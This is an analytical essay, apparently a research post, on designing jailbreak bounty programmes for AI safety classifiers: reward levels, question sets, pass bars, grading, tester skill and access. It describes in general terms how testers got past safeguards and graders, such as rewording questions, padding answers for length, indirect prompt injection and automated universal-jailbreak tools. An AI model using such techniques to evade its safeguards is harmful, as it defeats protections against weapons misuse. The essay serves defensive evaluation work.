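The number of newcomers did not rise noticeably in 2024, and most of them never found a valid bug, as in earlier periods. However, a small group were much more productive in their first six months than previous newcomers had been. This increase in productivity did not depend on any one of them. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers or willing to work harder for more money. They may also have moved from other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense. The number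 of newcomers grew in 2025, either as a delayed response to the rewards or because AI tools had made bug hunting easier.

One proposed explanation for these patterns distinguishes incidental researchers from professional ones. Incidental researchers come across flaws during other work or look for them as a hobby. They will report a flaw if the payment covers the trouble of reproducing it and writing it up, and paying them more makes little difference. Professional researchers treat bounties as a major source of income and go where the expected return is best. If most participants are incidental but professionals find most of the difficult bugs, a higher reward will barely increase the total number of finds but will greatly increase the number of the most valuable ones. This explanation fits the results well, but it could not be tested because the study had no data on participants' income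 or their work for other companies.

The effort formula from Gal-Or and colleagues gives another way to read these numbers. It implies that the elasticity of a tester's effort is the bounty's share of what a find is worth to her, counting both money and reputation. If finds are proportional to effort, an elasticity of 0.2 means that reputation is worth four times as much to her as the money. The share cannot exceed 1, so an elasticity above 1 can't come from the same people working harder at the same task. It requires new people, or old ones switching from other targets, and the Google data contain both. (The interval for high-merit bugs includes values below 1, so only the Tier 0 result clearly needs this explanation.)

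### Earlier estimates from HackerOne

Before the Google study, the main estimate came from *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), which put the elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. The paper used HackerOne data from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 50,000 valid reports. Zhao and colleagues had already found that programmes with larger rewards received more reports, but Sridhar and Ng were the first to publish an elasticity.

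Their regression predicts a programme's monthly number of valid reports from the logarithm of its average bounty, along with its age, industry and several other characteristics. The coefficient on the bounty is between 0.68 and 0.79, depending on the version, so doubling the bounty brings in about half a report more each month. The median programme receives four reports a month, which gives an elasticity of about 0.2 (0.79 divided by four). Half a report is a 50% gain for a programme that receives one a month but only about 1% for a programme that receives 40, so the published range should not be applied to programmes of every size.

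The estimate is probably too low. Sridhar and Ng used instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from effect, for the number of new programmes and the time companies take to resolve reports, but not for the bounty itself. If companies raise bounties when reports become scarce, as Google says it did, high bounties will tend to coincide with few reports, and the regression will underestimate the effect of money. They also lacked data on the severity of the bugs, and expected this to bias the elasticity downwards.

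HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners, who want exposure, are the least sensitive to price, and that the best hackers are more sensitive because they have other opportunities. This is only the managers' impression, but the Google data were later consistent with it. Sridhar and Ng also cite a figure attributing nearly 40 per cent of valid submissions to the top 7 per cent of hackers. The few most productive hackers could therefore respond strongly to higher rewards even if elasticity for the median programme is low.

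In the same regression, a programme at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th. Based on the estimated effect of bounties, a company would have to multiply its bounty by more than 40 to make up the difference. The model is unreliable that far outside its data, but the result suggests that higher bounties make up for only a small part of the loss as a target becomes harder.

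### When more pay improves the work

A higher reward can bring in more people or more hours without improving what they produce. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) studied this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 workers to different payment terms for proofreading an article with 20 planted spelling errors. All the workers were offered 50 cents, and some could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75 per cent of the errors that other workers had found. Those offered this bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those with no bonus.

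Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally improved as much as those offered it conditionally, which would be surprising if only the condition mattered. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers always suspect a requester may reject poor work, so they try harder when they have more money to lose. In support of this, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors when the researchers guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found at least one.

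In further experiments, the bonus had to be large enough to attract attention, but the exact threshold for earning it mattered much less. Bonuses improved quality only on tasks where people can do better by trying harder, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive. They identified these tasks by checking whether workers who spent longer produced better work. This helps explain why several earlier studies, which used easy tasks or tiny bonuses, found that pay made no difference. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a later result by Yin and Chen that higher pay improves the work of moderately engaged workers but has little effect on very engaged or very unengaged ones.

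Extra effort probably helps with jailbreaking, but much less steadily than with proofreading. Someone who reads an article twice will usually find a few more errors, whereas a tester can spend 20 hours on an idea and get nothing. A developer could similarly check whether testers who spent longer got more questions answered, but should interpret the result carefully, because testers who are making progress are more likely to continue.

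### Would jailbreak testers respond in the same way?

A search found no studies that varied the reward in AI red-teaming. The closest was *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, in which Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They found incentives ranging from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing the instructions while keeping the attacker and the method of attack fixed, and found that some features of the instructions predicted how often attacks succeeded. But the attackers were language models, which were not paid, so the simulations did not test the effect of pay. Whether the software results apply to jailbreak bounties therefore depends on how similar jailbreaking is to finding software bugs.

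People who can break a well-defended model can usually find other paid security work, and they can compare Anthropic's reward with OpenAI's, much as bug hunters compare Google's with its competitors'. A higher reward at one developer might therefore reduce testing at another. In both fields, a few people also seem to have most of the skill, so whether a campaign finds anything could depend on how that small group responds to the reward.

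These programmes have no close equivalent of the incidental researcher. Hardly anyone finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons by accident while doing other work, and the application and non-disclosure agreement deter people with only a passing interest. Some testers will still take part mainly out of curiosity or for their reputation. But incidental researchers probably explain much of the low elasticity for all of Google's bugs, so the high-merit estimate is a better starting point for universal jailbreaks. Doubling the reward would bring in about 20 per cent more finds at the lower elasticity and 134 per cent more at the higher one.

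Raising rewards in a jailbreak campaign would probably also draw a weaker response than it did at Google. Google's programme covers a huge range of products, so veterans could switch from lower-paying flaws to higher-paying ones without leaving it. If a campaign has one target and one prize, testers can't switch in this way, and the extra effort has to come from longer hours or from other programmes. A classifier that stays fixed for a campaign also has only the weaknesses it started with, while Google's engineers keep introducing bugs as they write new code. Finally, Google pays for each valid bug, whereas a first-to-find prize becomes less attractive as more people compete for it.

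Even a strong response would be hard to measure, because universal jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a developer runs two equally long campaigns against the same safeguard and doubles the reward for the second. If the first campaign finds none, the elasticity is undefined, because there is no percentage change from zero. If the first finds two and the second finds four, the elasticity would appear to be 1. But even if the reward had no effect, the second campaign would get at least four of the six finds about 34 per cent of the time.

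Grading every answer could help with this problem, because a developer can then compare how many questions each tester got answered at each reward level. This gives it far more data than a count of universal jailbreaks. However, a larger reward also gives testers more reason to write for the grader, so more answers could pass without the model revealing anything more useful.

OpenAI doubled its biology reward, but other terms changed at the same time and the company has announced no results, so the effect of the higher reward is unknown. A cleaner test would offer randomly chosen testers different rewards for attacking the same model in the same weeks. But testers would probably compare notes, and those on the lower rate would have good reason to complain. Raising everyone's reward halfway through would be fairer, but testers would have already used up their easiest ideas, so the increase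 might appear to have had no effect.

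## Writing the questions and defining success

A larger reward encourages more searching, but the number of jailbreaks a campaign reports also depends on what the developer counts as a jailbreak. The developer has to decide which questions to use, how many of them a jailbreak must get the model to answer, and how good the answers must be.

### Choosing a domain

The ten questions in Anthropic's first campaign covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Anthropic spread them evenly, a prompt that removed every safeguard in biology but none elsewhere would have got answers to only two or three, so it would not have counted as universal. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 set five questions, all on biology, and the same kind of prompt could have won $25,000. Someone who wants a biological weapon doesn't need the nuclear answers, so a broad list can make a dangerous attack look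 narrow. A biology-only list avoids this problem but does not test the safeguards in chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues advise developers to pick questions that a malicious person would need answered to make progress. This is hard because the developer also has to word each question so that it reveals nothing harmful, and the practical details on which a beginner would get stuck are probably the hardest to ask about safely. The unguarded model also has to be able to answer the question well. Its answers set the standard for the testers' answers, so if it can give little detail on a topic, an answer with half that detail will be worth very little.

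### How the bar alone changes the result

If an attack has, say, an 80 per cent chance of getting an adequate answer to each question, independently of the others, its chance of getting adequate answers to all *n* questions is 0.8ⁿ. That is about 33 per cent for five questions, 17 per cent for eight and 11 per cent for ten.

In its later campaigns, Anthropic counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five questions out of eight. The attack can do this with six, seven or eight answers, so its chance of passing is the sum of three terms:

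28 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2² + 8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 + 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.80

The 28 and the 8 are the numbers of ways to choose two failed questions and one failed question. The same attack on the same safeguard therefore passes four times in five under this rule, but only about one time in nine if it has to answer all ten of ten questions.

| Bar for success | 60% chance per question | 80% chance per question | 95% chance per question |
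|---|---|---|---|
| More than five of eight | 32% | 80% | 99% |
| All five | 8% | 33% | 77% |
| All eight | 2% | 17% | 66% |
| All ten | 0.6% | 11% | 60% |

To have an even chance of passing, an attack needs to succeed on about 68 per cent of questions if it has to answer more than five of eight, 87 per cent if it has to answer all five, and 93 per cent if it has to answer all ten.

The last column also shows what happens when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a jailbreak works perfectly but the grader wrongly fails 5 per cent of good answers. An all-ten rule would reject the jailbreak 40 per cent of the time, whereas the more-than-five-of-eight rule would almost always accept it. This is a good reason to leave some slack, particularly when the grader is a language model.

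An all-questions rule also makes it less informative when no jailbreak passes. Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests on an improved set of classifiers and found that no single prompt transformation got answers to all ten of their questions on chemical weapons. This is weak evidence by itself, since a transformation that worked on 80 per cent of questions would usually fail the same test. It is much stronger evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the attempts in that experiment succeeded, compared with 86 per cent without classifiers.

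### When questions are related or unequal

Questions in the same domain are not fully independent. An attack that gets one biology question answered will often get another answered, because the same classifiers screen both.

Suppose that four attacks in five are strong, with a 95 per cent chance of success on each question, and the fifth is weak, with a 20 per cent chance. The average is still 80 per cent, but an attack picked at random has a 48 per cent chance of getting all ten questions answered, up from 11 per cent, and a 62 per cent chance of getting all five answered, up from 33 per cent. Its chance of getting more than five of eight answered stays at 80 per cent. In the extreme case, where every attack gets either all the questions answered or none, 80 per cent of attacks pass whichever bar the developer picks. True universal jailbreaks are close to this extreme. The choice of bar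 matters most for attacks that are general but unreliable, which are probably much more common.

Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect. If an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success on one of eight questions and about an 89 per cent chance on each of the others, the average is again 80 per cent. But its chance of succeeding on all eight falls from 17 to 9 per cent, while its chance of succeeding on more than five rises slightly, from 80 to 84 per cent.

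Anthropic's first campaign had at least one question like this. Only four reports reached half detail on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. At most four of the 85 reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed could therefore have met a rule that required all ten answers, however well testers did on the other nine. So the finding that no report answered all ten depends heavily on a single question. That finding is reassuring if testers struggled with the question because the classifiers guarded the most dangerous step particularly well, but much less so if its rubric was unusually demanding. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

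The counts are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because testers chose which answers to submit. Someone who earns more for each extra question has good reason to start with the ones that look easiest. The developer could measure difficulty more cleanly by trying each submitted technique on all ten questions itself.

If an attack succeeds by getting answers to more than five of eight questions, a single hard question can't decide the result, but the questions the attack misses may be the ones that matter. Someone with full answers on six easy steps and nothing on two hard ones may be no closer to a weapon.

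### OpenAI's move from ten questions to five

OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 cut the number of questions that a single prompt had to get the model to answer from ten to five. If the questions are equally hard and independent, an attack's chance of passing with five is the square root of its chance with ten. An attack that succeeds on 80 per cent of questions becomes about three times as likely to pass, and one that succeeds on 60 per cent becomes about 13 times as likely. In the example with strong and weak attacks, the chance rises only from 48 to 62 per cent.

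These are the chances for one attack, but a campaign contains many. Suppose the testers come up with 20 unrelated attacks, each with a 50 per cent chance of passing each question. The chance that at least one attack passes every question is about 2 per cent with ten questions and 47 per cent with five. The developer would almost certainly report no universal jailbreak under the old ten-question rule, but would have a nearly even chance of reporting one under the new five-question rule.

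Most importantly, this calculation doesn't account for which questions OpenAI dropped. Suppose an attack had a 95 per cent chance of getting an answer to each of five easy questions and a 65 per cent chance on each of five hard ones. It would have a 9 per cent chance of getting answers to all ten. Dropping the easy questions would raise that chance only to 12 per cent, while dropping the hard ones would raise it to 77 per cent. The earlier list also included chemistry, so OpenAI may have written an entirely new set. An outsider who hasn't seen the questions can't tell whether the task became easier, or by how much.

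The number of attempts allowed could matter as much as the number of questions. OpenAI requires the prompt to work from a clean chat, but its programme overview sets no limit on how often a tester may run it. Models give different answers to the same prompt, so some failures are due to chance. If all failures were due to chance and a tester could try each question twice, a success rate of 80 per cent per question would become 96 per cent. The chance of answering all five questions would rise from 33 to 82 per cent. The chance of answering all ten would rise from 11 to 66 per cent, about twice the chance of answering five with one try each.

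The calculation also assumes a fixed attack, but testers adapt to the task. A prompt is easier to tailor to five questions than to ten, and people may spend longer on a target that looks achievable. Both effects would further increase the number of finds. The restriction to one product and the newer model could easily have outweighed all of this.

### How much detail is enough

Several of the later problems came from how Anthropic built its rubrics. For each question, a language model listed the key points in several of the unguarded model's answers, then merged the lists and kept the points that most of the answers shared. A high score therefore means that an answer resembles what the unguarded model usually writes, which is only loosely related to how useful the answer is. A correct answer that took an unusual approach would score badly. Because all points are worth the same, an answer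 with every minor point could also score well without the crucial one.

In one published example, an answer from the unguarded model scored 10 out of 12 on the rubric, and two testers' outputs for the same question scored 5 and 8. If 10 is a typical score for the unguarded model, both outputs reached at least half its usual level of detail. But Sharma and colleagues read both outputs and judged them less helpful for causing harm than the unguarded model's answer.

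Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the highest-scoring reports. Some testers had reworded a question so heavily that the model answered a much more innocent one that shared vocabulary with the original. Others had obtained very long answers that gained points through their length. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that keep the harmful request explicit. They concluded that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which here was the grading.

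Another of their experiments supports this. They gave a random tenth of the testers' prompts to a model with no safety training, and only about 16 per cent produced an answer that reached half detail. Many of the prompts were presumably early experiments, but Sharma and colleagues think the figure is low because testers had changed the meaning of the questions. With both classifiers switched on, the success rate was 0.5 per cent. That rate should be compared with the 16 per cent, since the other 84 per cent of prompts would have failed without any safeguard.

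I would still be wary of letting a developer who built the safeguard reject successes after reading them. It is better to fix the grader beforehand. For their later automated tests, Sharma and colleagues added a final check that the output answered the original question. They also lowered the detail requirement to a quarter of the topics in the unguarded model's answers and at least two distinct harmful topics. A high threshold is less necessary for screening out irrelevant answers when the grader can detect that the question has changed.

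Sharma and colleagues use an illustrative model of a weapons project to estimate roughly how much the level of detail in an answer matters. They assume that a person completes a step 95 per cent of the time with full detail, 50 per cent of the time with half, and 5 per cent of the time with less than half. For a ten-step project, that gives a 60 per cent chance of success with full detail and a 0.1 per cent chance with half. On these assumptions, an attack could get every question answered at half detail and still leave its user almost certain to fail. Real people can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it is easily large enough that a developer should report the two levels separately.

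Anthropic paid nothing extra for answers with more than half the detail and did not tell testers their scores, so testers had no reason to aim for full detail and couldn't see how close they were to it. The full-detail results therefore reflect only what testers happened to produce while pursuing a different goal.

### How instructions are worded

Testers also read instructions, which tell them what kind of harm to look for and how to go about it. Feffer and colleagues collected 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers, and found 13 ways in which the instructions and exercises differ. These include the length of the instructions, how precisely they name the risk, whether they give examples or define harm, the rules of conduct, the time limit and the incentives. The instructions range from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

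The simulations used real instructions that five organisations had given to human testers: Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and KAIST, a South Korean university. A language model rewrote each of the five for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, to their bodies and to their mental health) and at three levels of precision, from a broad category down to one named example, producing 45 versions. An attacking model then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five models with openly available weights. This made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored every response from 1 to 10, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

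| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Precision of the named harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for precision hide differences between kinds of harm. Naming a specific example raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7 to 22.7 per cent but lowered it for physical harm from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, the rate for physical harm fell much more, from 13.9 to 5.3 per cent. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. An attacker with broad instructions can also choose the easiest target within the category. Bounty questions about weapons are specific and concern severe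 physical harm, so they probably test a model where its defences are strongest.

The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the kind of harm and the precision, but length, examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Only two of the five sets of instructions, Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's, contained examples. So the seven-point difference is between two organisations' instructions and three others', and the two groups differ in many other ways. Running more attacks wouldn't help, because there would still be only five sets of instructions. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

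The researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model, with mixed results. When it was the target, the length of the instructions had no detectable effect. When it was the attacker, examples and definitions were no longer significant in the main test when the analysis allowed for other differences between the five sets of instructions. Both became highly significant once the researchers dropped that allowance. They justify dropping it because the two features never vary within a set, but without it the analysis may credit an example with an effect that comes from something else about the instructions containing it.

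The paper also claims that the choice of instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. This holds for the five models in the main experiment, which were all fairly easy to attack, but not when a well-defended model is included. Among the five, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. Adding the frontier model as a sixth target raises the factor for a change of model to about 5.7 (calculated from the published variance).

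One of the exercises that supplied the instructions had paid its human testers $38 and another had paid $2,000 for ten hours' work. The simulations used unpaid language models, so they did not reproduce this difference. Models also tend to imitate an example, whereas an experienced human tester may ignore it.

But even a modest effect of wording could matter when an attack has to answer all ten questions. If better instructions raised its chance on each question from 80 to 85 per cent, its chance of answering all ten would nearly double, from 11 to 20 per cent. A bounty can't follow the apparent advice to leave out definitions, because testers need to know what they will be paid for. It can include examples, though these may lead everyone to try the same things. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe them on the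 13 dimensions if the text is too risky to release.

### Showing the questions or keeping some back

Testers submit better reports when they know the questions. They can check their own progress, they don't waste weeks on something the developer won't pay for, and the developer can compare one report with another. But showing testers the rubrics would give away some of the information that the safeguard exists to protect, because a rubric lists the main points of a harmful answer. It would also make the grader even easier to exploit.

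Testers who can see the questions will fit their attacks to them, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose a bounty has ten questions, and testers try 20 unrelated attacks, each of which succeeds on 80 per cent of questions. There is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will succeed on all ten. The tester who submits it will believe it is universal, and the developer may too, but it is no better than the other 19 and would succeed on about eight of ten new questions.

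Unseen questions can reveal whether an attack was tailored to the visible ones. A developer could take an attack that has passed on the visible questions, try it on five new ones, and require answers to at least four. An attack with a 95 per cent chance of success on each new question would pass this test 98 per cent of the time, while a tailored attack with only a 50 per cent chance on each would pass 19 per cent of the time. The new questions must be about as hard as the old ones, or the test will measure difficulty instead of generality.

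Unseen questions are easiest to use when the rules require a single prompt, as OpenAI's do, because the developer can insert a new question and run the prompt without the tester. Many reports in Anthropic's first campaign relied on rewording each question separately. To test such a technique on a new question, the developer would have to do the rewording itself, perhaps less skilfully than the tester, or show the tester the question, which would then no longer be unseen. Developers can also limit how far testers tailor jailbreaks to particular questions by replacing some questions between campaigns, as Anthropic later did with four of its eight.

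Unseen questions make it harder to decide how to pay testers. If the reward depends on the unseen questions, testers can't judge how close they are to earning it, and some will give up or go elsewhere. If it depends only on the visible ones, testers have no reason to make an attack more general than those questions require. A reasonable compromise would be to pay the main reward for the visible questions and a bonus for the unseen ones. Testers would know whether they had earned the main reward before the developer ran the second test, and those who suspected that their attack was general would have a reason to make sure.

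## Choosing testers, access and feedback

After setting the questions, the pass mark and the prize, a developer has to decide who will attack the model and what access and tools they will have. A hobbyist who spends three evenings in a chat window will search for jailbreaks very differently from a specialist who spends three weeks with automated tools, even if both are trying to win the same $35,000.

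### Five kinds of tester

An open competition admits anyone who registers, but a bounty pool admits only applicants the developer has vetted. Contracted specialists work for a fee, and some are recruited from competitions. Kahn reports, for example, that Gray Swan invites top performers in its public contests to join private testing. Government testers work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. In-house testers are the developer's own staff.

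| Testers | Skill | Hours per person | Knowledge of the system | Tools | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Beginner to expert | Their own choice, usually unrecorded | Little, sometimes not even the model's name | A web page and whatever they bring | Organisers publish the results |
| Vetted bounty pool | Screened but uneven | Their own choice; about 26 on average in Anthropic's first campaign | A description of the safeguards | Whatever they bring, often with free queries | Almost none |
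| Contracted specialists | Chosen for the task | Set by contract | Whatever the developer shares, sometimes an unguarded model | Their own | Set by contract |
| Government testers | Specialist | Salaried time | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Custom automated tools | Summaries, often without the model's name |
| In-house team | Specialist | Salaried time | Nearly complete | Internal tools | Whatever the employer approves |

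The 26 hours is the mean estimate of that campaign's total effort divided by its 183 active testers. The hours each tester spent will have varied widely.

In-house testers can skip the weeks that an outsider spends learning how a safeguard behaves, but there are few of them, and they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's later classifiers, credits only two staff members with red-teaming them. OpenAI has tried to address the shortage of in-house testers in software security. According to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, it asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix weaknesses, then brought in an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, for a fresh perspective.

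### How widely skill varies

Some of the most detailed public figures on skill come from a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a security training company, in September 2025. Most of the 11 challenges required players to make a chatbot reveal protected data. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed the logs in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge, and a third of those (72) solved all 11.

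*Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, Bozdemir and Bertollo's summary for HackerOne, calls the distribution of talent bimodal and says that many players solved very little. The counts don't really support this. Below a top group that solved more than ten challenges, 52 players solved ten, which was the median, and 93 solved fewer. Of the 1,772 solutions in the logs, 460 came from those 93 players, or about five each. "Very little" better describes the 287 registrants who solved nothing, many of whom may never have tried.

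The gap is much wider on the hardest task. Nearly every active player solved the introductory challenge, but only 34 per cent solved the last one. All 124 players with at least ten solutions tried the last challenge, and 73 solved it. Of the other 93 players, 46 tried it and one solved it. This exaggerates the contrast a little, because solving the last challenge also helped a player reach ten. The two groups would have looked similar on an easy target, but a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model is presumably harder than anything in the contest. The 72 players who solved everything are the people a jailbreak bounty most needs to attract, but they all have the same score, so the contest cannot show how much they differ from one another.

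### Large prize competitions

Gray Swan's public competitions are much bigger. Participants try to make AI agents break their rules, often by planting instructions in material the agents will read. The table compares two of these competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week one from late 2025. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

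| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts per participant | About 900 | 585 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | $86 |
| Prize money per successful attack | About $2.80 | $4.60 |

These contests cost less than $5 per success, while Anthropic's bounty pays up to $35,000 for one universal jailbreak. At that maximum rate, the same $171,800 would have paid for fewer than five. But a success in these contests means only that one agent broke one rule in one scenario. Gray Swan also rewarded participants in the spring contest for the number of their successes, for speed and for being first to break a target, all of which favour quick, narrow attacks.

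A few people produced the most general attacks. In the late 2025 data, Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five main ones. The largest contained 63 attacks, all from one participant, and together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other participants each produced one of the next three groups.

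When skill is this concentrated, a campaign's result can depend on whether a handful of people take part. Suppose a bounty has 200 testers, of whom five each have a 20 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak and the rest each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The campaign has about a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one. If five ordinary testers replace the experts, the chance falls to 18 per cent, though the developer would still report 200 vetted testers.

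Vetting can't guarantee that the right five get in. Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan told Kahn that the best performer on the company's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at tricking models. A form that asked for security credentials might have rejected him. Repeated contests let organisers choose testers by past performance instead, and Gray Swan now holds them often. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the late 2025 competition up to August 2026, before the $300,000 challenge that autumn.

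### How long government experts take

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some of the few published figures for how long specialists take. Institute staff found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two unnamed systems released six months apart. This took ten minutes on the first system, where they could use a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours on the second, where they had to develop a new attack. The attacks got the models to comply with 98 and 89 per cent of harmful requests, respectively. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, but gives no estimate.

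The time needed to develop a jailbreak also depends heavily on the kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. In 2026 the team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of the institute's testing before launch, some developed within hours.

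These times don't include preparation. Davies's team had spent two years working with most of the leading developers and has its own software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom algorithm to send one system thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed. The team's seven hours are therefore not comparable with the same time spent by a new bounty tester.

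At the time of its trends report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In 2026, Anthropic stated that neither the institute nor other outside testers had found one in Claude Fable 5, which suggests that this record has ended, at least for the best-defended models.

### What experts found outside the bounty

The most important limit on bounty evidence is that bounty testers can miss jailbreaks that outside experts find. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Bounty testers sent this system 569,000 queries, and none found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the programme did find universal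 jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The experts' jailbreaks served the same purpose as the planted weaknesses proposed in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*. They showed that the safeguard had the kind of weaknesses the bounty was looking for, and that participants had missed them in several hundred thousand queries. So the lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty reports was not even weak evidence that none existed.

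It is much harder to say why the bounty testers failed, because Cunningham and colleagues do not name the experts or give their hours, pay or the exact standard their jailbreaks met. They thank the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for testing various versions of the safeguards, but do not link any of them to this result. Suitable tools do exist, though the experts may not have used this one: in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

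If the tools made the difference, Anthropic could have given them to its bounty testers and probably learned of the jailbreaks that way. If the difference was skill, better tools would have helped little, and Anthropic needed different people. Pay could also explain the result, even if many capable people knew about the bounty. Suppose an expert needs 200 hours for a serious attempt and has a 50 per cent chance of success. At the maximum bounty at the time, $35,000, she would earn $17,500 on average, or about $88 an hour. She would sensibly prefer a contract at $150 an hour, which pays $30,000 whether or not she succeeds.

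A developer could start to separate these explanations by lending automated tools to a randomly chosen half of its bounty testers. If only that half found universal jailbreaks, the tools would be the likely cause. If neither half found any, the developer could hire some of the same testers at a guaranteed rate and see whether longer, steadier work helped. Until somebody runs these tests, nobody can say which part of the successful combination, "substantial effort and automated tools", the bounty lacked.

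### Access, feedback and confidentiality

Anthropic used to give testers prepaid query credits but later switched to a version of the model that they can query for free. Free queries encourage effort, especially automated searches. An automated search of 50,000 queries at 5 cents each would cost $2,500. If it had a 5 per cent chance of winning $35,000, it would return only $1,750 on average, so a tester who had to pay would not run it. With free queries, she would spend only her time. She is also likely to submit more reports, since she can check for free whether an idea works on the remaining questions.

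Free access also attracts people who want to use the model for something else. Anthropic limits this access to authorised red-teaming. When Cunningham and colleagues count queries, they exclude users whose queries the classifiers refused 5 per cent of the time or less, because those users may not have been red-teaming.

Feedback makes effort more productive, because a tester who knows which answers passed can concentrate on the rest. In Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, participants saw each agent's response immediately and chose whether to request a judgement. They requested one for about a quarter of their attempts, and about 13 per cent of the judged attempts passed. Unlimited retries produce more false successes. If a grader wrongly passes 2 per cent of worthless answers, a tester with one retry has about a 4 per cent chance of getting such an answer through, while a tester with 50 independent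 attempts has a 64 per cent chance. Allowing a single retry, as Anthropic did in its first campaign, is a reasonable compromise because it lets testers fix a genuine near miss but gives them little chance to learn how the grader judges.

Practice material is another way to give feedback. When Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions, it showed testers the previous questions and their rubrics, and Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the quality of submissions. Testers could learn how much detail Anthropic wanted without seeing the rubrics for the new questions. However, testers who have studied old rubrics also know more about how to score well with the grader.

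Telling testers how the safeguard works changes where they look and helps them find more weaknesses per hour, because they spend less time guessing. After Anthropic's first campaign, further testing found a group of weaknesses that existed because one classifier evaluated the model's answers without access to the requests behind them. A tester who knew the design could have suspected this gap on the first day. But testers who share the same description may all look in the same place, submit more duplicate reports, and give less attention to weaknesses the description doesn't suggest.

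Informed testers have an advantage over most real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, so they treat the resulting success rates as an upper bound for attacks of that kind. However, they withheld the models' names and gave each participant a different set of anonymous labels. This stopped participants from crowding around whichever model they expected to be weakest, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

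Non-disclosure terms probably reduce effort, because testers can't build a reputation on what they find. Anthropic's testers also can't name other participants, which makes it hard to find collaborators. Academics who need publications have little reason to join. Gray Swan offers public leaderboards and training certificates, which may be worth more than $86 to someone looking for a job in security. It is less clear how non-disclosure terms affect what gets reported. Testers who have signed can report a jailbreak only to the developer, so the developer should receive more of what they find. But someone who already has a jailbreak may prefer to publish it rather than apply.

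Confidentiality allows a developer to share more with testers, including questions and details of the safeguards that it would not give to the public. A programme without confidentiality might attract more people but have to tell each of them less.

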